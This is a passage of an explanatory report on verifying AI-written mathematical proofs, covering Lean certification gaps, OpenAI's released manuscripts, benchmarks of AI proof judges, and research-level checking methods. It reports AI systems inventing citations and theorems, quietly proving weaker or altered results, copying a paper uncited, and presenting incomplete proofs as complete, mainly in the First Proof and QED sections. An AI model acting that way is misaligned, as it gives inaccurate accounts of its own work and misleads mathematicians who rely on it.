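A formal proof also doesn't certify the written proof that accompanies it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning they sometimes predict infinite speeds. Scientific American reported that certification in Lean almost guaranteed that the proof was correct.

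A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then compared the paper with the code. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), they report that Lemma 8.6 in the paper claims a stronger estimate than the one in the Lean code it cites. The code therefore doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. GPT-6 Astra's assessment of the lemma agreed with theirs, which suggests that AI systems can help find such mismatches, though we can't tell from one example how many they miss.

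The mismatch probably doesn't threaten the theorem. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. But the Lean certificate doesn't cover the paper's version of Lemma 8.6, so a mathematician who wants to use the lemma elsewhere has to either have that version checked separately or use the weaker one from the code.

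### What formalising costs and what it leaves out

Formalising can take far more work than writing the original proof. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, its written proof was 18 pages long. Epoch AI reports that the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that wasn't yet in Lean's library, which therefore had to be proved in Lean rather than cited.

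AI companies can now formalise some proofs quickly. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, in *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року*, reports that OpenAI formalised an October proof about the behaviour of waves within a day. Both examples are OpenAI's own successes, so they don't show how long a typical proof takes or how often attempts fail.

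FrontierMath Erdős tests solving and formalising together more systematically. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved any, and it resolved two. With larger budgets and repeated attempts it resolved five, at a total computing cost of more than $220,000.

Some failed attempts may have contained a correct argument that the model couldn't formalise within the budget. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that the scores may therefore substantially understate mathematical ability. Treating every unformalised proof as wrong would mean rejecting many correct proofs, even though Lean almost never accepts an incorrect one.

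The benchmark excludes some areas of research because their conjectures can't be stated with Mathlib's definitions or a few short additions. It also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, although mathematicians would often regard that as a definitive result about the conjecture.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, and OpenAI promised to add more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative as saying that about half the results were released without full verification. The figures don't quite match, perhaps because OpenAI counted some results as verified by other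 means.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A proof assistant's kernel catches this kind of mistake, so a faithful formalisation would have exposed it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, correcting proofs and clarifying hypotheses among other changes. At least 17 manuscripts therefore had problems, and there may be more, since nobody had yet checked all 722.

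It isn't clear who found the errors. Fakti reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says experts found the error that led to the withdrawals.

The outside checking that Infobae described in late November consisted of individual mathematicians' impressions, not a systematic audit. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the proofs without Lean versions. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the manuscripts as AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found the ones he looked at cited other authors better.

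Later in October, OpenAI announced a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which sets a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. It arranged closer checking for this result. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean version, and that three complexity theorists will examine the result. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, so unlike Erdős, who died in 1996, they can say whether the Lean statement captures what they meant.

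### Understanding a proof and choosing a problem

People also read accepted proofs to learn more than the formal statement contains. One of the conjectures that GPT-6 Astra disproved, #74, concerns networks in which every small piece is almost two-colourable, meaning that two colours are enough once a few links are removed. The Lean proof shows that three colours are enough for the whole network if the permitted number of removals grows slowly enough with the size of the piece, but it doesn't specify how slowly. Adamczewski and Bloom noticed that the argument seems to work for a growth rate of about log n / log log n, though the kernel hasn't checked that claim.

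The kernel also can't show that a result is new. After Aristotle proved #728, a forum participant searched the literature for an earlier solution and found none, but Sothanaphan acknowledges that one could still exist.

Lean also could not help decide which problems belonged in the benchmark. Bloom chose them from 652 open Erdős problems, looking for ones that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. He calls the choice "a very personal and subjective judgement" and admits a bias towards his favourite topics. For example, seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Erdős offered prizes for some problems, based on how important or difficult he thought they were, but Bloom left out some with large prizes and included many with none.

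Bloom's selection matters because earlier counts of solved Erdős problems mixed important questions with obscure ones. Many of the problems AI systems had solved were ones mathematicians had forgotten, and the solutions were straightforward modifications of known techniques. Bloom expects that every mathematician interested in Erdős problems would choose differently, so there is no agreed list of important problems. An AI system could propose its own list, and mathematicians might prefer it to Bloom's, but it couldn't be checked against a standard answer. Later work may show which solutions led to useful methods, but anyone deciding what to work on has to choose before that evidence exists.

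## Course and competition proofs marked by AI judges

Students and most mathematicians write their proofs in ordinary prose and never translate them into Lean, so somebody has to read them. Homework and competition proofs are the easiest to mark because they are short and the marker usually has a correct solution to compare them with. Researchers can also test AI judges thoroughly on these proofs by paying experts to mark the same ones.

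In tests on university mathematics up to July 2026, even the best AI judges accepted a quarter to two-fifths of the flawed proofs. They also rejected some sound proofs for leaving out steps that experts routinely leave out.

### Agreement with expert markers

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI judges on 272 university problems in ten subjects. Five AI models from 2025 tried to solve each problem, producing more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours marking them. Where possible, two experts worked independently on each problem and a third settled disagreements. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which allows only minor gaps in the exposition.

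The experts passed 67.7 per cent of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model from Meta, passed 90.2 per cent, including about three-quarters of those the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro, which the researchers considered the strongest of the seven judges, passed 74.1 per cent overall and 38.0 per cent of the proofs the experts had failed.

DeepSeek-V3 had the pass rate closest to the experts', at 72.2 per cent, but it often disagreed with them about which proofs should pass. Out of every 100 proofs, the experts passed about 68. DeepSeek-V3 passed about 59 of those, plus 13 of the 32 that the experts failed. The two pass rates were close only because its 13 or so false acceptances nearly offset its 9 or so false rejections.

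Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tested newer judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Experts with doctoral-level training labelled 888 AI-written proofs of problems at undergraduate and PhD-qualifying level. The researchers scored each judge by its balanced F1:

balanced F1 = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

- A is the share of sound proofs that the judge accepts.
- R is the share of flawed proofs that it rejects.

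Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two shares, so it falls closer to the lower one than an ordinary average would. For example, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 95.3 per cent on sound proofs and 32.0 per cent on flawed ones. The ordinary average is about 64, but the balanced F1 is 47.9.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best balanced F1, at 65.1. This measure credited a judge for rejecting a proof only if its reasons also matched the experts'. GPT-5.5 had the best score on verdicts alone, at 76.0.

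| Judge | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73% | 55% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71% | 56% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 39% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39% | 32% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 35% | 4% |

For about 18% of flawed proofs, GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict but its explanation didn't match the experts'. A student who got that feedback might try to repair a correct step.

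A model that writes proofs well may still mark them poorly. Claude Opus 4.8 solved more of the undergraduate problems than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but caught far fewer flawed proofs. On 31 harder problems, Kong and colleagues found that models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more flawed ones (a rank correlation of 0.78). But the correlation between proof writing and balanced F1, which also penalises rejecting sound proofs, was only 0.21. This was partly because GPT-5.5, which wrote the best proofs, rejected many sound ones when marking.

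Older judges did better on competition problems. In *Hard2Verify*, experts spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in AI solutions to 80 recent competition problems. GPT-5, released in 2025, reached a balanced accuracy of 89.7 per cent on whole solutions, but only 70.6 per cent when it had to name the first wrong step.

GPT-5.5 is newer, but its balanced accuracy on AdvancedMathBench was only about 76 per cent, probably because the proofs were harder to judge. Kong and colleagues deliberately retained proofs on which a smaller AI judge kept changing its verdict. Hard2Verify, by contrast, included 72 solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, whose errors were the easiest for all the judges examined to catch. Only four of those solutions were entirely correct. Comparing scores across different benchmarks therefore can't show whether judges are improving. None of these three benchmarks tested the models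 of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, which may well do better.

### Generous marking

A generous judge accepts a polished proof even when a key step is unjustified. One solution in Hard2Verify, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as the same polynomial. But different polynomials can be equal at a point, as x² and 2x are when x is 2. The human markers caught the mistake, while the open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

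AI judges sometimes fill gaps in a proof themselves. In an example from Naik and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B made up the justification for cases that a proof had left out, then accepted the proof. One prompt from the researchers' search for better prompts makes use of this tendency by telling the judge to try repairing the proof and to reject it if it needs specific changes.

Presentation seems to affect AI judges' marks a little. Gonzalez and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max tended to give higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, though the correlations were only about 0.16. The area of mathematics matters more. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct a new object, Llama 4 Maverick's marks averaged 0.36 higher than the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1.

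### Over-strict marking

Suppose a student uses a standard method from complex analysis to find the area under the curve 1/(1 + x²) along the whole number line. The student closes the line with a large semicircle, integrates around the loop, and states that the semicircle contributes nothing in the limit. A specialist accepts that statement because the semicircle's length grows in proportion to its radius, while the function on it shrinks like one over the radius squared. An over-strict AI judge fails the proof because the student didn't write out this estimate.

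Gonzalez and colleagues attribute harsh marking in complex analysis to this kind of demand. DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked about 0.15 below the experts there, even though DeepSeek-V3 was too generous with flawed proofs overall. Kong and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-5.5, which had penalised things like conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless notation in 94 of the 95 sound proofs it rejected.

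A checker that uses Lean can still mark prose proofs too strictly. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that uses Lean to check proofs in natural language. Of 56 fully correct proofs from the paper's user studies, the system marked 11 as containing an error and another four as incomplete.

Whether an omission is acceptable also depends on the audience. A first-year student may have to prove a theorem that a researcher can cite. To test whether judges could adapt to this, Gonzalez and colleagues gave them a second set of marking instructions that penalised advanced theorems used without derivation. GPT-5.2 Pro's agreement with the experts barely changed, and the judges' average mark for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs fell only from 0.957 to 0.926.

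The researchers conclude that the judges largely ignored the stricter instructions, but they also report that the human experts deducted heavily for advanced shortcuts without being instructed to. Some of the judges' apparent leniency may therefore reflect a different standard rather than missed errors. A teacher who cares about such shortcuts has to set the standard, then check a few marked scripts to see whether the AI judge applies it.

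In a course, over-strict marking is easier to correct than generous marking, because students have little reason to appeal against a mark that is too high. A student who loses marks for a sound proof has a reason to complain, and the teacher can then check the disputed step.

### What a marking scheme changes

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, measured how much AI judges gain from the materials that human markers have. Their benchmark, ProofBench, contains 145 problems from six competitions and 435 solutions by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Five experts with competition experience marked the solutions from 0 to 7. The researchers then gave AI judges a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither. This table shows how far the judges' average mark was above or below the experts':

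| Judge (all 2025 models) | Neither | Reference solution only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.9 | +0.5 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | +1.0 | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.5 | +1.3 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 |

Every judge was too generous when it had neither a marking scheme nor a reference solution. For most judges, the marking scheme made a much bigger difference than the reference solution. The scheme for one 2025 problem, for example, allows at most three marks for a solution that stops after a particular early step, but a judge without the scheme could see where the solution stopped and still give it four.

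The experts used the same marking schemes, so part of the improvement reflects agreement about partial credit rather than better detection of errors. This agreement still helps teachers, who need the right marks as well as the right verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the schemes from the reference solutions, which reduced the human work, and the experts judged about 85 per cent of the drafts to be reasonable and high-quality.

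With both documents, o3 came within one mark of the experts on 76.5 per cent of solutions. Two experts marking the same solution came that close to each other 87.5 per cent of the time, but they had practised marking together, so this is a demanding comparison. QEDBench also sets a demanding standard, since its experts averaged about three-quarters of an hour per proof. A teaching assistant with a hundred scripts to mark in an evening would probably do worse, but none of these benchmarks measured that, so they can't show whether AI could take over ordinary course marking without marking getting worse.

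### When the reference solution misleads the judge

An AI judge can make errors if it treats everything in a reference solution as compulsory. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* three times. An AI judge compared each proof with the one in Thomas Heath's English translation. It flagged errors in 29 of the 1,395 proofs, and two of the researchers, who have mathematical training, confirmed 26 of them.

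The other three were proofs of Propositions 9.9 and 9.10. The versions given to the models concern only square numbers, but Heath's proofs also cover cubes. The AI judge reported a missing case because Claude had left out the cubes, even though Claude had proved exactly what the question asked.

About nine in ten of the judge's flags were right. The share of errors the judge caught is unknown, because the experts didn't read most of the accepted proofs. For its general check, that share can't have been very high, since the check found only 15 of the 26 confirmed errors. A separate check for contradictory geometry, such as points in inconsistent positions, found the other 11 in proofs that had passed the general check.

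Li and colleagues also ran the experiment once with Claude Fable 5.1 and once with GPT-6 Astra, and the AI judge found no errors in the models' 930 proofs. The newer models may have made no errors, or the judge may have missed subtler ones. The experts reviewed flagged errors only in the Claude Opus 4.6 proofs, so their review doesn't show which explanation is right.

### What repeated votes change

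Someone without a marking scheme can still ask an AI judge for several verdicts and combine them, but the effect depends on the voting rule. Suppose a judge notices a particular flaw in 30 per cent of independent readings. If it reads the proof nine times and the majority decides, it catches the flaw about one time in ten. If a single objection is enough to reject the proof, it catches the flaw 96 per cent of the time. But under that rule, a sound proof that the judge wrongly objects to in 5 per cent of readings would fail 37 per cent of the time.

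Kong and colleagues applied the single-objection rule from *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) to a judge they had trained themselves. With eight readings per proof, the judge caught 85 per cent of flawed proofs, up from 77 per cent, and accepted 79 per cent of sound ones, down from 81 per cent. The gain is much smaller than independent readings would give, which again suggests that the judge misses some errors systematically. However, the test had only 94 proofs, so a handful of verdicts could account for the difference.

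*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Requiring unanimous approval made accepted proofs more likely to be sound, while majority voting accepted more of the sound ones. Unanimity was not the outright winner its researchers had predicted. The best cheap open models agreed with human pass-or-fail verdicts as well as frontier models did, at 1 to 10 per cent of the cost.

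Taking a majority vote among quick readings by the same model may improve its marking very little. In Hard2Verify, up to 16 votes from gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference to its marking of individual steps. Letting the model reason for longer raised its balanced F1 from 59.7 to 70.9.

Varying the readings seems more useful. Naik and colleagues combined 12 readings made with eight different prompts and accepted a proof if at least eight readings approved it. On one set of competition proofs, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5 to 85.2 per cent. Combining different models can also help. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) averaged the marks given by a small Nemotron model and two versions of Gemini, and the result correlated at about 0.8 with human marks on 90 proofs. A single Nemotron reading was far from the human mark on about eight of those proofs.

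Using the same marking schemes, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 0.34 marks more out of 7 than Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose marks were closer to the human ones. A teacher who changed models halfway through marking would therefore treat some students more generously than others.

### Why these aids are missing for new results

Markers usually derive a marking scheme from a reference solution, which exists only after somebody has solved the problem. A mathematician with a proof of an open conjecture has neither. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark for research-level computer science, notes the same limitation for its own AI judge, which sees only the statement and the proof. Another benchmark had reported over 90 per cent accuracy for a judge with a reference proof, but that figure doesn't show that a judge without one is reliable.

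Training a specialised judge has a similar problem. Kong and colleagues trained theirs on about 2,000 expert annotations, many of which covered other proofs of the same problems used in their benchmark. Their test shows that the judge can handle new proofs, but it may not do as well on new problems. A judge can always vote on a proof several times, but choosing how many objections should be enough to reject the proof requires examples that experts have already marked, preferably of similar difficulty.

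Naik and colleagues gave their judges neither a marking scheme nor a reference solution, which is closer to the conditions of new research. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an average balanced accuracy of 87.7 per cent. But the problems came from competitions, and the model's training data may have included solutions to some of them.

Researchers don't always trust AI marking, even when reference solutions exist. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced an automatic marker that had a reference solution and specific guidelines for each problem, but still relied on human experts for its primary results. In ProofBench, removing the reference solution and guidelines reduced the share of solutions on which o3 came within one mark of the experts from 76.5 to 49.5 per cent.

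## Research-level proofs: which errors AI review has missed

A checker reading a new research proof has only the proof and the literature it cites. Flawed AI-written proofs that get past AI review often work out the routine steps in detail but justify the hardest one with a phrase such as "by standard arguments" or a citation to a theorem that doesn't exist. Newer methods that look for specific errors catch more of these, and they have found mistakes that people had missed. But in the two larger tests on research proofs, they still missed roughly 40 per cent of the errors they were looking for.

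### What the First Proof referees found

Some of the best evidence comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians pose problems that they have solved but not yet published, so AI systems can't look up the answers. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports how four AI systems did on ten of these problems, each of which had a human proof of at most eight pages. Thirty expert referees marked the 39 AI solutions without knowing which system had written each one, with two or three referees per solution.

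The referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. To choose between minor and major revisions for a mathematical error, they considered whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. Poor writing or missing citations could not lower a correct proof's rating below "minor revisions".

Seventeen solutions passed, meaning that they were flawless or needed only minor revisions. Between them they solved seven of the ten problems.

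| System | Solutions | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received one prompt per problem. The other three systems are harnesses, programs that call such models many times and try to check their citations. ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness both relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so the table gives some idea of what the extra work achieved. The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as the plain model and solved the same five problems. ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much and solved two problems that the plain model failed, though server errors stopped it from submitting anything for one that the plain model solved. Momus used a different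 model, and its developers reported technical faults that corrupted its run.

These results show which errors remained in the proofs after the harnesses had tried to remove them. They don't measure the share of errors the harnesses' checks caught, because the rules called for a solution to every problem, so a harness may have submitted a proof that its own checks had found flawed.

### Hard steps hidden behind citations

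Larry Guth of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology contributed a geometry problem that none of the systems solved. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, which contains no such statement. The answer followed trivially from that theorem, so a checker that tested only whether each step follows from the last would have found nothing wrong. All three referees noticed that the theorem was invented.

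Another problem can be stated using coins. A total weight of 1 is divided among several coins, each of which lands heads with probability p. The task is to find every p for which, however the weight is divided, the coins that land heads have a total weight of at least p with probability at least p. The value 0.4 fails because, with three coins of equal weight, at least two must land heads to reach a weight of 0.4, and the chance of that is only 35.2 per cent.

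Mathematicians suspect that every p up to one third works, but nobody has proved it. The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both submitted proofs that depended on two lemmas, citing published papers that don't seem to contain either one. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of the UCLA harness's lemmas and noted that a slightly weaker form of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would imply a version of another open conjecture. The two systems probably went wrong in similar ways because they share a base model. If one of them had checked the other's proof, it would probably have missed the errors too.

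Other false citations were harder to spot. For a problem about randomly driven equations, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows a negligible set of exceptions. Dealing with those exceptions was the problem's main difficulty. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate this error. For a problem on matroids, ProofCouncil cited two sources for a key claim, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees think the claim is probably true, but they spent a long time working out how one might prove it.

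Referees flagged missing or faulty references in at least 23 of the 39 solutions. In at least 12 of them, a citation was wrong, didn't support the claim or was invented. Many of these faults did not affect the mathematics. For example, three systems correctly solved a problem by Richard Schwartz by closely following his recent paper on a related question. Two of them never cited the paper, and one of those two had copied parts of it almost line by line, including the labels. The referees passed all three solutions because the proofs were correct, but the organisers say that a journal would have flagged such a submission from a person as plagiarism.

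*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problems in AI coding agents asked to prove research-level results. Without a dedicated citation check, a high percentage of the citations were invented, misattributed or otherwise faulty. The models also sometimes changed the problem, for instance by adding an assumption or proving only a special case. The resulting proof could be valid, so a checker would catch the change only by comparing the theorem with the original question. In First Proof, the UCLA harness answered Guth's problem by proving a weaker theorem.

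### When a system admits that its proof is incomplete

At least five of the 22 failed solutions in First Proof included a statement that they were incomplete. On the problem about randomly driven equations, the UCLA harness's solution listed conditions that would be enough to prove the result, with a note that it hadn't shown any of them held. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro presented its solution as a complete proof. The editors rejected both, since the grades depended mainly on correctness.

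A reader can see the admitted gap straight away, but finding the hidden one took a specialist who knew exactly what the cited theorem says. Scoring could reflect this difference by penalising wrong proofs. If a correct proof earned one point, an admitted failure earned nothing and a wrong proof lost one point, an AI would gain from claiming success only when it thought its proof was more likely right than wrong. With a penalty of nine points, it would have to be more than 90 per cent confident.

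### Three ways of looking for specific errors

An AI judge normally reads a whole proof and gives a verdict. Several groups have tried giving it small, definite questions instead. An example from *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) shows why this might help. One AI-written competition proof establishes that a certain set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma assumes this means that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. That doesn't follow, because the set could contain 1 and −2. Someone who sees the two statements side by side will notice the mistake, but in a long proof they may be pages apart.

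#### Proposing errors and then testing them

Nie and colleagues call their method OSVERIFY. It rests on the idea that testing a suspected error is easier than finding one. The method works as follows:

1. A model splits the solution into two parts at a suitable boundary, then splits each part again. This gives up to seven overlapping passages, from the whole solution down to its quarters.
2. For each passage, the model lists possible errors while keeping the full solution in view. In the example, it might write that the lemma needs all the numbers to have one sign, while the earlier result rules out only opposite pairs.
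3. The model then receives one suspected error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It does this 16 times for each suspected error.
4. The method rejects the solution if enough of the 16 votes call any one error serious.

The earlier figures on human review came from this method, tested on solutions to First Proof problems. With false rejections capped at 5 per cent, the method raised the catch rate of a deliberately weak model from 35.9 to 58.0 per cent. Nie and colleagues then trained the model on 1,687 suspected errors to tell serious ones from imaginary or minor ones, and the catch rate rose to 62.3 per cent. This gain on research problems is encouraging because the training examples came from competition-style problems.

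More training of this kind can't remove every miss, because the model can't confirm an error it never proposed. Nie and colleagues seem to have reached that limit on the competition solutions in Hard2Verify, where the untrained version caught about 85 per cent of flawed solutions and training the second stage brought no improvement. Splitting the solutions into smaller passages also stopped helping after about the second split.

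#### Rewriting the proof in self-contained blocks

Pseudo-formalisation uses the structure of a Lean proof but keeps ordinary prose. A model rewrites the proof as blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. It then checks each block separately, assuming that the blocks it depends on are correct. In the example, the block for the faulty lemma lists "the set does not contain both d and −d" among its premises, next to an argument that needs a stronger assumption. A final step filters out trivial objections and gives a verdict as strict or lenient as the user wants.

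Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on 16 First Proof solutions in which referees had found 24 errors. Using GPT-5.5, the method found 66 per cent of the errors in one run, while an ordinary AI judge using the same model found 54 per cent, a difference of about three errors. About three-quarters of the reports from each matched an error the referees had found. Repeated runs raised the method's share to 71 per cent but hardly improved the ordinary judge's.

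This test probably makes both methods look better than they would on typical research proofs. Barkallah and colleagues kept only solutions on which all the referees agreed, which removed the borderline cases. Only three of the 16 solutions were sound, far too few to measure how often either method rejects a sound proof.

They also assembled 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later disclosed errors in their revision notes. According to one note, for a paper on algebraic surfaces, the proof of a lemma is wrong and nobody knows whether the main result is true. These errors are natural rather than planted, and full papers give a checker much more to read. Even after eight runs with a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, both methods missed roughly 40 per cent of the 109 known errors. Both methods also reported several other errors per paper, some of which may be real, since the notes cover only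 mistakes that somebody had noticed.

As with translation into Lean, a model that rewrites a proof before checking it may repair or alter the proof, and then check something the author didn't write. Barkallah and colleagues therefore have a model compare the two versions and correct any differences, but that comparison is another AI judgement that can be wrong.

#### Making the checker fill in the details

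Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, has the model expand a proof instead of criticising it. For every step, the model must write a more detailed derivation and list what the derivation uses from earlier in the proof and from outside it. Each outside result needs a proof or a precise source. In the example, the model would have to derive "all the numbers have the same sign" from "there are no opposite pairs", and it would fail. A step that the model can't expand stays open, and the method rejects the proof if five further attempts make no progress on the open steps.

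On 21 solutions to First Proof problems, this method rejected all 10 flawed proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 sound ones. An ordinary judge based on GPT-5.4 accepted two or three of the flawed proofs in each run. All the ordinary judges accepted one flawed proof that expressed false claims in unfamiliar, technical-looking mathematics.

Catching all ten flawed proofs is limited evidence of reliability, because a checker that misses one in five would still catch all ten about 11 per cent of the time. Sun also tried a simpler method that judged one sentence at a time. It got as many proofs right overall but accepted one flawed proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right when simply told to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that it had learned from online discussions of these problems. It is also possible that asking a model for flaws works better than asking whether a proof is correct,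 and the results fit either explanation.

The three false rejections came from conventions that specialists leave unstated. Two sound proofs divide by matrix entries that the problem's definition allows to be zero but that specialists assume are positive. This resembles the over-strict marking of course proofs, except that a research author can use the objection to add a sentence that helps readers from other fields.

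The research-level tests of these methods all used First Proof problems, except for those that used the 100 papers with disclosed errors. Sun took proofs from the first batch of ten problems, Barkallah and colleagues from the second, and Nie and colleagues from both. Solutions and expert comments for these problems are online. Barkallah and Sun both took steps to keep this material out of their tests, though Sun couldn't rule out that a model had seen some of it in training.

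### Mistakes that people had missed

Human experts also miss errors in proofs, sometimes simple ones. The Hard2Verify specialists wrongly marked five solutions as valid, including one about a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. That solution claims that every cut must run all the way across the original rectangle. But if you cut a square in half horizontally and then cut only the lower half vertically, the vertical cut stops in the middle of the square.

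Nie and colleagues applied OSVERIFY, this time with frontier models, to 11 OpenAI preprints that each claim to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. They report that in all 11 it found nontrivial mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed and that human experts confirmed. The main conclusions still held after corrections.

Whether these count as false acceptances depends on what OpenAI's models were supposed to check. If they were checking whether the theorems are true, they were right to accept the preprints. If they were checking whether the written proofs work, at least some of the mistakes probably mattered, because other mathematicians may reuse a lemma without knowing that it needs repair. The First Proof rule for separating minor from major revisions would help, but applying it would require a list of the mistakes, which Nie and colleagues don't give. They also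 don't say how many false alarms the experts had to dismiss. A checker that finds a real error in every paper is useful if it reports three or four possible errors per paper, but much less useful if it reports a hundred.

OSVERIFY also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a statement about elliptic curves that had been open for over 50 years. According to Nie and colleagues, the error had been missed by people and by 12 rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro. This shows how little repeated AI reviews can add when they keep missing the same thing. It doesn't prove that OSVERIFY is generally better than those models, since nobody would have reported a draft on which it found nothing. Shurui Liu is an author of both the proof and the OSVERIFY paper, so an independent group should repeat the comparison on other drafts.

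Nie and colleagues say the method also led authors to revise papers already published in leading journals. Mathematicians can use such error reports without trusting the checker when it approves a proof, because an expert can examine each reported step.

### When the AI checker's approvals were right

QED, a system from An and colleagues that writes and checks proofs without human help, has the best record for approvals. Seven experts proposed 18 research projects with no known solution. QED solved five of them. In tests with GPT-5.5, it produced 214 candidate proofs and its verifier accepted 17. The experts who had proposed the problems confirmed all 17.

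QED's verifier seems well suited to catching the failures that the First Proof referees described. It first compares the theorem word for word with the original question and checks that each cited source contains the exact statement attributed to it. The part of the system that writes the proof has to mark the key original steps, so it can't skip the hard part unnoticed. The verifier then checks the logic line by line, with access to the finished proof but not to the reasoning that led to it.

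An and colleagues had earlier used one model to write and check proofs in separate calls, and it often missed flaws in its own work. In the later test, GPT-5.5 also wrote and checked the proofs, but the experts found no false acceptances. The stricter procedure may therefore matter more than using a different model as the checker, although this wasn't a controlled comparison.

An and colleagues call the result a false-positive rate of zero, meaning that none of the 17 accepted proofs was wrong. With so few proofs, the long-run share of accepted proofs that are wrong could still be as high as 16 per cent. The real uncertainty is greater because QED solved only five projects, so several of the proofs probably address the same problem and aren't independent tests.

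Much less is known about the 197 rejected candidates. An and colleagues withhold full details of the unsuccessful projects because people are still working on some of the problems. They describe many of the problems as longstanding and difficult, so most of the rejected proofs were probably flawed. But without expert verdicts on those proofs, nobody can calculate the false-rejection rate. If 17 of them were sound, the verifier would have rejected half of all the sound proofs and still have a perfect record on the ones it accepted. A mathematician whose only candidate proof of an important conjecture was rejected would want to know the false-rejection rate before giving up on the proof.

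### Why mathematicians still want to read proofs

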